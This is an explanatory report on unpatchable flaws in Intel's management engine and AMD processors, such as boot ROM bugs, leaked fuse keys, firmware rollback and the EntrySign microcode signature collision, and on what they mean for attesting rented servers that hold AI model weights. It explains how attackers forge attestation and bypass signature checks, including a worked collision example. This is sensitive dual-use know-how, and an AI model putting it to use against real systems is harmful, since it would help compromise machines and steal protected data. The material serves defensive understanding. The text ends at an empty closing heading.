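# Unpatchable flaws in processors and management engines, and what they mean for trusting AI compute

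## The layers beneath the operating system, and what makes a flaw unpatchable

An unpatchable flaw is a security weakness in a processor, chipset or management controller that no update can remove. Makers fix most software flaws by writing a corrected version, which owners then install. In the lowest layers of a computer, the faulty part sometimes cannot be rewritten, because the code, a secret key or the circuit layout became permanent when the factory made the chip.

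Bugs that are never fixed are commonly called "forever days", a play on "zero day", the term for a flaw that attackers use before the maker has a patch. Schneier (2012), in *Forever-Day Bugs*, took the phrase from an article about industrial control systems, many of which had no patching mechanism. It referred to bugs that makers acknowledged but never fixed, sometimes adding a warning to the manual instead. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Forever Days, Silicon Immutability and the Crisis of Unpatchable BootROM Vulnerabilities*, apply the phrase to flaws in the first code that a chip runs. The term has a stricter meaning for this hardware, because the maker cannot repair chips it has already sold, even if it wants to.

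Such flaws matter for AI because developers often train and run large models on servers they don't own. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. To know what a remote server is running, a developer has to rely on evidence from the layers beneath its operating system.

### From power-on to a running program

When a server receives power, a small separate computer starts before the main processor cores. In Intel machines this is the management engine, usually part of the chipset, the circuitry that connects the processor to the rest of the board. AMD puts an Arm core on the same silicon as the main cores and calls it the AMD Secure Processor (ASP). In AMD's EPYC server chips, the ASP initialises the platform before the main cores begin to execute instructions (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026).

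The small computer starts by running its boot ROM, code fixed in the chip at the factory. The boot ROM finds the next piece of software in a flash memory chip on the mainboard, checks the maker's signature and hands over control. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, traced the next steps on AMD's Milan generation of EPYC chips. A loader brings in AMD modules that set up the hardware, including the main memory. Once they finish, the firmware that manages protected virtual machines overwrites them and stays in memory. Intel's management engine has a comparable job. According to Intel (2020), it authenticates and loads the firmware of other blocks in the chipset, such as the power management controller.

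The main processor can now start, and another series of checks begins. *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (Yao and Zimmer, 2021) describes Intel's version, which starts with microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor that carry out complex machine instructions. Microcode checks a small startup module signed by Intel, which then runs from a cache inside the processor instead of ordinary memory (Intel, 2024). The module checks only the first block of the server maker's firmware, because checking the whole image would take too long, and that block checks the rest. The firmware then checks third-party code, including the operating system's boot loader. TianoCore's *Additional Control Flows*, documentation from an open-source firmware project, describes the same sequence.

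On a cloud server, the boot loader usually starts a hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, and each customer's operating system runs inside a virtual machine. The table describes an Intel server; on AMD machines, the ASP does much of the early boot work.

| Layer | Who writes it | Where it is stored | Who can change it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Chip maker | In the silicon | Nobody, after manufacture | Nothing |
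| Management engine firmware | Chip maker | Flash chip on the board | Chip maker, by signed update | Boot ROM |
| Microcode | Chip maker | In the processor; updates in flash or in a file | Chip maker, by signed update | The processor |
| Startup module | Chip maker | Flash chip | Chip maker, by signed update | Microcode |
| Main firmware | Server maker | Flash chip | Server maker, by signed update | Startup module, then the firmware's own first block |
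| Boot loader and hypervisor | Software vendor or cloud operator | Disk or network | Operator of the host | Main firmware, against a list of accepted keys |
| Customer's operating system | Vendor chosen by the customer | Disk image | Customer | Depends on the set-up |

Microcode updates are lost when the machine loses power, so the firmware or the operating system has to load them again at every boot. *The Linux Microcode Loader*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a method that reads the update from a file very early in the boot, and lists machines that their manufacturer no longer supports as one use for it. The machine's owner can add or revoke keys in the list of those accepted for boot loaders, so this check protects the owner against outsiders but does not protect a customer against the owner.

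Not every server uses all the checks its chips offer. A server maker turns on AMD's counterpart to Intel's check of the main firmware by permanently recording its own key in the processor. Shen and Qin report that the vast majority of motherboard makers leave AMD's check unconfigured.

### Signatures, fuses and version numbers

Each check in the chain works the same way. The maker signs its code with a private key, and the machine verifies the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who could replace the public key could make the machine accept any code, so the machine needs one copy that nobody can replace. Chip makers store that copy, or a short hash of it, in fuses, which are bits on the chip that can be programmed only once. Yao and Zimmer explain that on Intel machines, the flash chip holds signed lists of further keys and hashes, which the server maker can update. The startup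 module checks the first list against the hash in the fuses, and that hash stays the same for the life of the board.

Every chain of this kind begins with a component that no earlier component has checked. Engineers call it the root of trust, and every later check assumes it is correct. They deliberately make it permanent, because if an update could change it, a forged update could too. As a result, any mistakes in it are also permanent.

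Fuses hold secrets as well as public values. During manufacture, Intel writes a random 256-bit chipset key into the fuses of each chipset, and the boot ROM derives further keys from it every time it starts. The boot ROM copies the secrets out of the fuses, then locks the fuses until the next reset so that software running later cannot read them.

A signature proves who issued a piece of firmware, but not that it is the latest version. If a maker ships version 8 to fix a serious fault in version 7, version 7 still carries a valid signature, and an attacker who can write to the flash chip may be able to reinstall it, which is called rollback. The usual defence is a security version number (SVN), a counter that rises when an update fixes a security flaw, together with hardware that stores the highest value and rejects firmware with a lower one. This defence is far from universal. Of the eight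 chipset families listed in Intel's 2020 paper, four had no hardware rollback protection for the management engine, and in three of the other four it worked only if the system manufacturer had enabled it in production.

AMD added a second defence, which makes the version number part of a cryptographic key. Shen and Qin describe the derivation. Each chip has a secret root seed, and the boot ROM starts from it and applies a one-way hash function H over and over:

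s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ).

Firmware with version number n receives a key derived from sₙ. Someone who knows s₈ can compute s₇, s₆ and every lower value, but computing s₉ would require running the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. Attackers who break into old firmware and steal its keys therefore cannot pose as a machine with newer firmware. The loader, the firmware for protected virtual machines and the microcode each have an 8-bit version number and their own step in the key derivation. The boot ROM has no version number because it never changes.

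This scheme makes rollback detectable but doesn't prevent it. Shen and Qin point out that the Milan boot ROM has no rollback protection, so it still starts an old, faulty loader. Only someone who requests proof of the machine's version and checks it will notice.

### Checking a machine before sending it a secret

Suppose a company rents a virtual machine and wants to send it the key that decrypts the company's model weights. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read and write all of the virtual machine's memory and registers, so the cloud operator, or anyone who has broken into the hypervisor, could take the key. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area meant to prevent this. Examples include Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. The memory controller encrypts that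 machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and the hardware detects attempts by the hypervisor to swap or replay memory pages.

The company cannot see from outside whether the protection is on, or even whether the machine exists. It therefore relies on attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which firmware and software the machine is running. Asad and colleagues describe the SEV-SNP procedure roughly as follows.

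While the virtual machine is loading, the ASP computes a digest of the machine's starting contents. For each page of memory, it hashes the previous digest together with a hash of the new page, its address, its type and its permissions. Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, gives a different digest. The company has worked out the correct digest beforehand, so it must be able to rebuild every component of the image byte for byte.

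Once the virtual machine is running, it creates a new key pair for an encrypted connection and requests a report from the ASP. The virtual machine can include 64 bytes of its choice in the report, and it uses them for a hash of its new public key and a random number that the company has just sent. The random number shows that the report is new, and the public key ties the report to this connection. The ASP signs the report with its attestation key, which is derived from the chip's fused secrets and firmware versions.

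The company reads the chip's identity and firmware versions from the report and fetches the matching certificates from AMD. It follows these certificates up to AMD's root key. It should keep its own copy of that key, since an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a false one. It then verifies the signature on the report. A valid signature shows only that the report came from AMD hardware, so the company must also check that the digest is the expected one, debugging is off, the firmware versions are not below its minimum, and the 64 bytes match. If all these checks pass, the company sends its secret over the connection.

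The company now knows that a genuine chip, with certain firmware, started a certain image. It does not know whether the program in the image has bugs, or whether anyone has broken into it since. It must also trust AMD that the silicon contains no backdoor, that AMD keeps its root keys safe, and that the ASP's firmware has no exploitable faults. Asad and colleagues present this as a trade in which the customer stops trusting many parties in the cloud and trusts one chip maker much more. The whole arrangement depends on the attestation key staying inside the chip, because anyone else who holds the key can sign a false report that passes all the company's checks.

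### Four reasons why a flaw may outlast every update

The simplest reason a flaw can't be patched is that the faulty code is in the boot ROM. Wilson and Donnelly describe checkm8, which a researcher published in 2019, as a memory-handling error in the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 processors. No later version of the phone's software can alter that code. In laptops and servers, CVE-2019-0090 affects the boot ROM of Intel's management engine. The maker can correct the next chip, as Intel did, but the old ones keep the flaw for as long as they are in use.

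A flaw may also last because a secret in the fuses has leaked. The secret can't be changed like a password, because the factory burned it into the chip. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed of Milan processors using only software. An update might block their method, but it cannot make a known seed secret again. The same difficulty arises when the fuses hold only a public value. A presentation at UEFI DevCon (2025), a conference for firmware developers, discussed why devices were still vulnerable to a years-old leak of the private keys that manufacturers use to sign firmware for Intel's boot check. The fuses in the affected machines contain the hash that marks those keys as valid, so the machines will continue to accept them.

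Other weaknesses come from the circuit's design rather than from a coding mistake or a lost key. AMD's designers, for example, chose a form of memory encryption that turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext each time. An attacker with an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot, can exploit this regularity. An update cannot put a different encryption engine into the memory controller, but the maker can sometimes limit who sees the effect. Current AMD processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, according to Asad and colleagues, while older ones remain exposed.

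The last reason is that a patch exists but nobody can enforce it, or a remote customer cannot prove that the machine has it. If an Intel chipset lacks hardware protection against rollback, someone with access to the flash chip can replace the corrected firmware with the faulty version. AMD's fix for EntrySign, a flaw in the check of microcode signatures, helps a remote customer only if attestation shows that the fix is active. AMD has extended its attestation reports to address this problem. The newest format that Asad and colleagues describe records which mitigations are in force, so a customer can tell whether a machine has applied a given protection or merely has recent firmware. NIST, the US standards institute, also notes that owners may rarely or never update a device's firmware.

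The Milan seed shows how these reasons can combine. Anyone who has the seed can compute the key for every version number, and so sign a report that a machine's firmware is fully updated when the machine is running something else. Even if AMD patched every other fault in the chip, the customer would still have no evidence from that chip that the patches were installed.

### Workarounds, and who can reach a flaw

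An unfixable flaw may not be exploitable, because manufacturers often block the ways an attacker could reach it. Intel did this with CVE-2019-0090. The boot ROM in the older chipsets cannot be patched, so Intel changed the surrounding firmware to keep other parts of the chipset from accessing the management engine's memory at the moment it is vulnerable.

Intel says that for most of the affected systems, the latest firmware can prevent *known* attacks, except a physical rollback to certain older versions. Both qualifications apply to workarounds in general. Because the flaw remains, a researcher needs only a new route to it, not a new flaw. A workaround in updatable firmware also lasts only as long as the firmware can't be rolled back. An owner who has enabled rollback protection may reasonably treat the flaw as closed for now. Otherwise, the owner should assume that anyone able to rewrite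 the flash chip can make the flaw exploitable again.

Whether this matters depends on who the attacker is, and above all on what access they have. An ordinary user, who can only run programs on the machine or rent one of its virtual machines, cannot exploit most of the flaws above unless another bug first gives them control of the host.

The administrator of the host already has that control. According to Asad and colleagues, a hostile hypervisor can decide which physical memory a virtual machine uses, interrupt it, pause it and take snapshots of it. Shen and Qin add that an administrator can replace or downgrade the firmware in the flash chip without opening the case, for instance through the baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC is a separate networked computer on the server board that lets operators control the machine remotely, even when it is off. Anyone who steals an administrator's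 credentials gains the same powers.

An attacker with physical access to the machine can also attach an interposer, disturb the supply voltage at a chosen instant to make the chip skip a check, or open the chip's package. These attacks require possession of the hardware and some special equipment, so security bulletins tend to rank them lower. However, Shen and Qin note that some attacks on the memory system that researchers first carried out physically can, in certain cases, be done from software.

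A threat model specifies which of these attackers a protection is meant to withstand, so the severity of a flaw can depend on the threat model. On a company's own server, a flaw that requires administrator rights gives an attacker little they don't already have, though it may help them hide or keep their access after the operating system is reinstalled. In a TEE, the hardware is meant to keep the administrator out, so a flaw that administrators can exploit defeats its purpose.

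The TEE technology SEV-SNP treats physical attacks on running hardware as out of scope. In a typical cloud, one company both operates the hypervisor and houses the machines, so the customer has to distrust that company as the hypervisor's operator but trust it with physical access to the hardware. Many customers will accept this from a large cloud provider, which has a reputation and contracts to protect. It is much harder to accept when the hardware's owner is the party whose claims the attestation is supposed to test.

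## Intel's management engine: the boot ROM flaw of 2019

Intel's management engine, the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), has its own processor core, memory and boot ROM. Its software is based on MINIX, a small free operating system, according to The Register's *'Unfixable' boot ROM security flaw in millions of Intel chips*. In May 2019, Intel disclosed CVE-2019-0090, a flaw in the way the engine starts, and rated its severity 7.1 out of 10 (Intel, 2019). Later chips have a corrected design, but most of the chipsets Intel released in the five years before 2020 will always have the flaw.

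### What the engine controls

The engine loads the firmware of other blocks in the chipset and supports Boot Guard, Intel's check that the manufacturer signed the main firmware. It also provides a built-in Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which protects disk encryption keys and signs evidence of how the machine started. Finally, it controls who may unlock the chipset's debug functions, which let Intel's engineers inspect and control a chip from the inside.

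In laptops and desktops, the engine also lets companies manage their computers remotely and protects copyrighted video. Servers run a different version of its firmware, called Server Platform Services, which does neither but on some models measures and limits the server's power use.

An attacker who controls the engine can interfere with all of this. According to Intel, the attacker could start altered main firmware and compromise the operating system through it, read whatever the built-in TPM protects, take over other blocks in the chipset, or make a server's power readings unreliable.

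### A filter that starts switched off

A block in a chipset can read and write another block's memory without involving that block's processor core. In the engine, a filter called the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) controls this access. The hardware tags every request with the identity of the block that sent it, and the filter admits only requests from blocks that the engine's lowest-level code has authorised.

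When the engine comes out of a reset, this filter is off until the boot ROM switches it on. During that time, which lasts several hundred microseconds, any block with the right kind of connection can read and write the engine's memory. The boot ROM has already placed its page tables in that memory before it switches the filter on, according to The Register, which cites a summary by the researchers who found the flaw. Page tables determine where in memory a processor core finds its code and data, so an attacker who alters them can divert the core to other instructions without changing the boot ROM.

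An unnamed Intel partner reported the flaw first. Researchers at Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, then found it independently and said they had noticed it by reading the documentation.

To use the gap, an attacker needs code running in another block when the engine leaves a reset. The engine leaves a reset when the machine boots, when the engine wakes from a low-power state, and whenever something resets the engine alone. According to Intel, the attacker can break into the firmware of a suitable block, install their own firmware on a machine that the manufacturer failed to lock, or gain direct access to the connection. The suitable blocks vary between chipset generations.

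Intel made the filter active from the start in later chips, but in older chips the filter's initial state is as permanent as the boot ROM.

### The keys that depend on the chipset key

The attacker mainly wants the chipset key, which is stored in the fuses only in encrypted form. Intel encrypts it with the Fuse Encryption Key (the "family key" below), which is the same for a whole family of chipsets. This encryption protects the chipset key from a well-equipped laboratory that can use an electron microscope to see which fuses the factory burned. Without the family key, the laboratory learns only the encrypted values (Positive Technologies' 2025 article *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*).

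At each start, the boot ROM has the chipset key decrypted and derives a set of working keys from it:

working key = HMAC-SHA256(chipset key; fixed label, SVN)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard one-way function. Each working key has a different label, and all but a few also depend on the security version number (SVN), so that new firmware gets new keys. Before starting the firmware, the boot ROM erases the chipset key and the family key.

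One working key protects the data the engine stores in the flash chip, another protects the engine's saved state while it sleeps, and a third produces the identity of the built-in TPM. Windows can use that TPM for BitLocker disk encryption on machines without a separate TPM chip, so someone with the chipset key could read the contents of an encrypted disk.

The boot ROM also derives a key that protects check values for the engine's firmware. The engine compares its firmware modules with these values to boot faster. An attacker with this key can alter a module and compute a matching value. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Intel Chipsets Allows Hackers to Obtain Protected Data* quotes the researchers as comparing this to the theft of Intel's firmware signing key, but limited to one machine.

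Attestation depends on the same secrets. The fuses hold a private key for Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a scheme in which an engine proves it belongs to a group of genuine Intel engines. If a firmware flaw leaks this key, Intel can revoke it, publish corrected firmware with a higher SVN, and send a new EPID key to machines that have installed the new firmware. A machine shows it has that firmware by using a working key derived from the chipset key and the new SVN.

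This recovery fails if the chipset key itself leaks, because the attacker can then compute the working keys for every SVN, including versions Intel has not yet released. Intel acknowledges that it cannot carry out the recovery securely once someone has compromised the boot ROM. The seed extracted from AMD's Milan processors creates the same problem.

Normally only the boot ROM can read the fuse secrets, but according to Positive Technologies, it leaves them readable when the engine runs a special debug module. The company calls this a backdoor that Intel's engineers could use to decrypt users' data, and advises against relying on the built-in TPM. However, it has never seen a copy of the module, so the exception itself is better supported than any claim about how Intel uses it.

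### What Positive Technologies demonstrated

The researchers tested a machine with Intel's Cannon Point chipset, found in computers with Coffee Lake and Whiskey Lake processors. The demonstration was possible only because the manufacturer had not completed the step that Intel calls end of manufacturing.

At the end of production, a manufacturer is supposed to lock the rules on which software may write to which part of the flash chip, and to disable certain factory commands. The same step makes the chipset take its security settings from real fuses. Until then, it takes them from an imitation of the fuses in the flash chip, so the factory can still change them. One setting is the hash of the public key that authenticates firmware for the sensor hub, a small block that handles a computer's motion and light sensors. On the unfinished machine, the researchers could substitute their own key and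 run their own code in the sensor hub. From there, they wrote to the engine's memory while its filter was off.

The researchers used this access to copy the boot ROM, but they did not obtain a decrypted chipset key. In March 2020 they told SecurityWeek that they had found a way to recover the key in encrypted form, but five years later Positive Technologies wrote that a working proof for reading the fuses through this flaw "remains open". The attack has to win a race against the boot ROM. The researchers found it too unreliable for reading the fuses, and by then they had a better method.

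In 2021 the United States sanctioned Positive Technologies over alleged ties to Russian intelligence, SecurityWeek reported. The sanctions are a reason to be cautious about the company's predictions, but not to doubt that the flaw exists, since Intel confirmed it, described the test in detail and credited the researchers.

### Unfixable, or mitigated

The two companies drew very different conclusions. Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* stated that no firmware update could repair the flaw and that nobody could detect the theft of a chipset key. Its examples of attacks involved a stolen laptop and a dishonest supplier. The company also thought a remote attack was possible in some cases, such as when a manufacturer allows remote updates of the sensor hub's firmware. It recommended moving to tenth-generation or later processors.

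Mark Ermolov, one of the researchers, expected to have the family key by the middle of 2020. He wrote that once someone extracted it, "utter chaos will reign", and that attackers would forge hardware identities and decrypt hard disks.

Intel emphasized physical access and updates. For Cannon Point, new engine firmware makes the chipset's internal network block the dangerous requests before the engine sleeps or resets, and lifts the block once the filter is on again. In June 2020, Intel described a second workaround, for the low-power Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake chips, where an attacker could send the requests through a USB debug connection (tracked separately as CVE-2020-0566). The update disables that connection on finished machines. Intel also pointed out that the chipset and attestation keys are unique to each machine.

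Intel and Positive Technologies disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Intel states in its white paper that the boot ROM in the older chips cannot be patched, so "unfixable" is accurate. Positive Technologies had also warned that Intel's 2019 update closed only one of several routes, and the USB route confirmed this within months. Intel is right that the family key alone does not unlock any particular machine. An attacker would still have to extract the encrypted fuse values from each one, which makes forgery on the scale Ermolov described unlikely.

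Unique keys give attestation limited protection, though, because an attacker needs only one machine's key to pass off a false machine as genuine. The stolen key works until Intel learns of the theft and revokes it. The attacker can own the machine, take as long as necessary to extract its key, and then use the key from anywhere.

### Rollback, and which servers it affects

Intel's workarounds are in the engine's firmware, so an attacker can try to undo them with a rollback, which reinstalls an older version. The obvious choice is a version with the flaws covered by INTEL-SA-00086, an advisory on the engine's ordinary firmware, which Intel patched in 2017. Ermolov and his colleague Maxim Goryachy presented one of these flaws at a conference that year and said it gave access to most of the data and processes on a device. Versions with these flaws also predate the workarounds of 2019 and 2020,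 so a rollback removes both the 2017 patches and the workarounds.

Intel published tables showing which chipsets have each problem and which have hardware protection against rollback. The following combines them.

| Chipset family | Example machines | CVE-2019-0090 | Flaws of INTEL-SA-00086 | Hardware anti-rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPT | Skylake PCs, Greenlow servers | Affected | Affected | No |
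| KBP | Kaby Lake PCs | Affected | Affected | No |
| LBG | Purley servers and workstations | Affected | Affected | No |
| DNV | Harrisonville servers | Affected | Affected | No |
| BXT-P | Apollo Lake devices | Affected | Affected | If the manufacturer enabled it |
| GLK | Gemini Lake devices | Affected | Not affected | If the manufacturer enabled it |
| CNP | Coffee Lake PCs, Mehlow servers | Affected | Not affected | Yes, with support in the main firmware |
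| DNV-AD | Carlake driver-assistance systems | Present, but no known way to exploit it | Not affected | If the manufacturer enabled it |

All four families without anti-rollback also have the 2017 flaws in their older firmware, so an attacker who can rewrite the flash chip can install a version with those flaws. Three of the four are used in servers. Purley is the platform for Intel's first two generations of Xeon Scalable processors, which many data centres bought. The later server platforms Whitley and Eagle Stream have the corrected hardware.

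Intel (2019) calls this kind of downgrade a physical attack and advises users to keep possession of their machines. This advice is sensible for laptop owners but does not help customers who rent servers, because the operator has possession of the machines.

An attacker also has less to gain from a server in some respects. Server firmware for the engine does not load sensor hub firmware, even on chipsets that contain a sensor hub, so the route that Positive Technologies demonstrated does not directly apply to servers. Servers lack the engine's remote management and video protection too, so they have no secrets of that kind to lose. Boot Guard, the authentication of other firmware and, on some models, the built-in TPM and power readings remain at risk.

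Intel adds that some protections in the main processor do not depend on the engine. One is SGX, which protects part of a program from the rest of the machine, although its clock and counter service on PCs does depend on the engine. Another is VT-d, a filter that can stop a compromised engine from reading the main memory. Intel says software must configure VT-d properly, but that software starts after the main firmware, which an attacker who controls the engine may be able to replace. VT-d is therefore a better defence against an engine compromised on a running server than against one compromised before boot.

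### The family key, five years late

The better route the researchers had found was CVE-2021-0146, which Intel (2021) disclosed in November 2021, again with a severity of 7.1. It affects Pentium, Celeron and Atom chips of the Apollo Lake, Gemini Lake and Denverton generations. Help Net Security reported in *Intel chip flaw could enable attacks on laptops, cars, medical devices (CVE-2021-0146)* that carmakers used one of the affected series in more than 30 models.

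The flaw is in the debug hardware. Normally, unlocking a chip for debugging does not reveal its real fuse secrets, because the chip then supplies a substitute key. The chip should also be unable to return to the locked state without a power cut, since changes made during debugging might otherwise persist in a chip that appears locked. The researchers used the chip's own voltage regulator to disturb the supply voltage of the block that records the debug state. The block returned to its locked state, the changes stayed in place, and the chip released the encrypted fuse secrets. Intel issued firmware updates, but according to Positive Technologies, only new circuits can remove the underlying weakness.

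The researchers still needed the family key, which the engine keeps in a dedicated storage unit. This unit can load a key into an encryption circuit without letting the firmware read it. But Intel had assigned the family key to the unit's less protected mode, in which the firmware can overwrite parts of a key after the unit has loaded it.

Anyone who can overwrite a key piece by piece can also guess it that way, by comparing encrypted results. The 128-bit family key has 16 bytes, so guessing it one byte at a time takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, compared with up to 2¹²⁸ for guessing it whole.

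In 2020 Intel had explained its choice by saying that the storage unit cannot hold the type of key that the EPID private key is, so the boot ROM has to decrypt it into ordinary engine memory. Positive Technologies replies that the encryption circuit would have allowed this in the protected mode too, and that Intel's firmware developers misunderstood their own hardware.

On 20 March 2025, almost five years after Ermolov's date, Positive Technologies published the feared family keys, but only for Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, two families of low-power chips that Intel no longer makes. The company published none for Cannon Point, on which it had demonstrated the original flaw, or for any mainstream server chipset. It says newer chips handle their family keys the same way, which would matter if someone found another way to run code inside their engines.

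Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025), a reply to a press release from Positive Technologies, maintained that a machine is not susceptible if it has all updates and its manufacturing steps were completed. The researchers had physical access to machines that did not meet these conditions. Positive Technologies had said in the release that an attack needs no soldering or other change to the hardware. It saw the main danger in the supply chain, where someone could plant malicious firmware during assembly or repair. Intel's conditions do not exclude this, because an owner cannot tell from a machine's current state whether anyone read out its secrets before the updates were installed.

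In its reply, Intel also lists the C620 series, the LBG family in the table above, among the potentially affected chipsets. It recommends checking that the manufacturer enabled "hardware-enforced" control of firmware versions, but its 2020 table shows no hardware anti-rollback for that family. Unless Intel means some other mechanism, owners of servers with these chipsets cannot follow the advice in full.

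### The root keys of SGX

Researchers used the debug access that exposed the engine's secrets to reach the main processor of the same low-power chips, where they decrypted Intel's microcode. In August 2024, Ermolov announced that he had extracted two SGX root keys, which the processor stores in its own fuses. SGX attestation depends on one of them, the Root Provisioning Key.

Intel (2024) replied that the extracted key was still encrypted, and that even a decrypted key would compromise only the machine it came from. Of the chips vulnerable to this attack, only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, supported SGX. TDX, Intel's newer technology for whole virtual machines, was not affected. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* agreed that attackers could not use the keys while they were encrypted and said no remedial action was needed.

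Nineteen months later, on 31 March 2026, Ermolov claimed to have extracted the Global Wrapping Key, which decrypts the SGX key of an individual Gemini Lake chip. Intel (2026) again stressed physical access and outdated firmware, but did not repeat that the SGX key remained encrypted. In April 2026, Intel added the problem to its 2022 advisory on debug hardware in these chips (Intel, 2022) as CVE-2026-20709, "Use of Default Cryptographic Key in the hardware". It rated the severity medium and said it would provide no additional mitigations.

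Few people would run a large AI model on a Gemini Lake chip, and none of this shows that the SGX keys of Intel's server processors are exposed to the same attack. But by the time of Ermolov's 2026 claim, other researchers had extracted attestation keys from SGX and TDX servers through the memory bus. The Gemini Lake case does show that a chip maker may be able to do little once a root key has been extracted. Intel added a reference to the advisory to its attestation service's records for the first affected version of the chip, and described the change as informational. A customer who receives an attestation from such a chip has to notice the reference and decide whether to refuse the machine.

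## AMD's microcode signature check

EntrySign is a flaw in the routine that the main cores of AMD's Zen processors use to check whether a microcode update comes from AMD. Google's security researchers reported it to AMD in September 2024. AMD's fix works, but the faulty routine is permanent, so the machine must reinstall the fix at every start, before anyone can use that routine.

### What microcode controls

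A processor core translates simple instructions directly into internal operations. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* explains that more complex instructions go through a microcode decoder, which can branch and call subroutines within a single visible instruction. RDRAND, which supplies programs with random numbers, is one of these complex instructions. *EntrySign*, a talk by the Google researchers Rizzo, Janke and colleagues, says that microcode also implements virtualization and the transitions between privilege levels. The talk places microcode below the operating system's kernel and System Management Mode (SMM), in which the board's firmware runs hidden from the operating system.

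Whoever controls microcode can therefore change what instructions do. The Google researchers demonstrated this with a patch that made RDRAND always return 4. Programs use random numbers to create encryption keys, so an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Kollenda's group wrote a small virtual machine entirely in microcode, which suggests that a patch can contain almost any program that fits.

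The factory's microcode is in read-only memory. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) found that older AMD chips store updates in a small writable memory that shares an address space with the read-only memory. An update can therefore replace some routines and jump back to the factory's version for the rest.

### How the processor checks an update

AMD's K8 and K10 chips, from the 2000s, had so little protection that an attacker could install any microcode update, according to *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020). Zen processors check each update's signature. The update includes AMD's public key. The processor reduces this key to a short value and compares it with one fixed in the chip. It then reduces the microcode to a short value and uses the key to verify AMD's signature on that value.

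Both steps need a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value so that nobody can find other data with the same value. AMD instead used CMAC, a message authentication code meant for parties who share a secret key. The sender computes a value from the message and the key, and the recipient repeats the calculation to confirm that the message came from someone who has the key. CMAC does not stop someone who knows the key from finding two messages with the same value.

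AMD signs one update for many chips, so they all need the same CMAC key. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that reading the key out of one processor would compromise every other processor that uses it. Google says this might be done with an electron microscope or by measuring power consumption. But the key had already been published as an example in NIST's description of CMAC. Google's researchers recognised it in an old Zen 1 processor, and AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4.

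### How to make two messages collide

CMAC cuts a message into blocks M₁, M₂ and so on, and encrypts them in a chain:

C₀ = 0, and Cᵢ = E_k(Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ).

E_k is encryption with the key k. ⊕ (XOR) compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so XORing a value with the same number twice returns the original value. The last C is the message's authentication value. Real CMAC also mixes a number derived from k into the last block, but anyone who knows k can compute that number.

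AES, the cipher AMD used, has 128-bit blocks. In a toy version, the blocks are numbers from 0 to 15, and E(x) is the remainder when 5x + 3 is divided by 16. The genuine message is 2, 7, 9. The attacker wants a message that starts with 4 and ends with 1 but has the same authentication value.

| Step | Genuine message | Altered message |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 2 | 4 (chosen) |
| C₁ | E(0 ⊕ 2) = 13 | E(0 ⊕ 4) = 7 |
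| Second block | 7 | 5 (calculated) |
| C₂ | E(13 ⊕ 7) = E(10) = 5 | E(7 ⊕ 5) = E(2) = 13 |
| Third block | 9 | 1 (chosen) |
| C₃, the authentication value | E(5 ⊕ 9) = E(12) = 15 | E(13 ⊕ 1) = E(12) = 15 |

The attacker finds the middle block by working from both ends. The new first block gives C₁ = 7. The last encryption must again receive 12, so C₂ has to be 12 ⊕ 1 = 13. Only E(2) gives 13, so the second encryption must receive 2, and the middle block must be 7 ⊕ 2 = 5. The attacker can do this because the key lets them see the intermediate values and run the encryption backwards. With a longer message, the attacker still calculates one block and freely chooses all the others.

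A proper hash function has no key, so everyone can see its intermediate values, but nobody knows how to force them to chosen values. SHA-256, a widely used standard, also contains something like a cipher, but it uses the message block as the cipher's key and then adds the previous value to the result. An attacker therefore cannot simply solve for the block that leads to a chosen value. The general method is to try one message after another, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to match a given 256-bit value.

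Google researchers broke both of AMD's uses of CMAC. They made new public keys with the same CMAC value as AMD's key, and an attacker who knows the private key matching one of them can sign any update. They also made a patch with the same CMAC value as one AMD had signed, so AMD's signature is valid for both.

### Who can use it, and what it does to SEV-SNP

An attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine, to load a forged patch. The patch disappears when the machine restarts (Tom's Hardware, *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*). *Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026) describes infections that survive restarts and the installation of a new operating system, but gives no example. Bryant works for Intel, AMD's main competitor. For an infection to survive a restart, the attacker would have to reload the patch at every boot or use it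 to alter something that persists, such as the board's firmware.

The flaw has two identifiers because its consequences depend on the threat model. CVE-2024-36347 covers the processor in general, including the possible compromise of SMM. Spain's cybersecurity institute lists its severity as 6.4 out of 10 (INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36347* (2025)). CVE-2024-56161 covers confidential virtual machines, which are supposed to be safe from the host's administrator, and AMD rates it 7.2.

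Memory encryption does not prevent this attack, because a core has to work on decrypted data, and microcode controls the core. In the earlier example of model weights on a rented machine, the cloud operator could load a patch that reveals the decryption key or weakens the encrypted connection. Google's published sample does neither. Its RDRAND patch also sets a flag that marks the number as invalid, so correctly written software rejects it. The danger to SEV-SNP is a strong inference from what microcode can do, and AMD accepts it, stating in its bulletin that an attacker could read and alter a protected virtual machine. AMD also lists the two older versions of SEV as affected.

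### Disclosure, and the tools Google published

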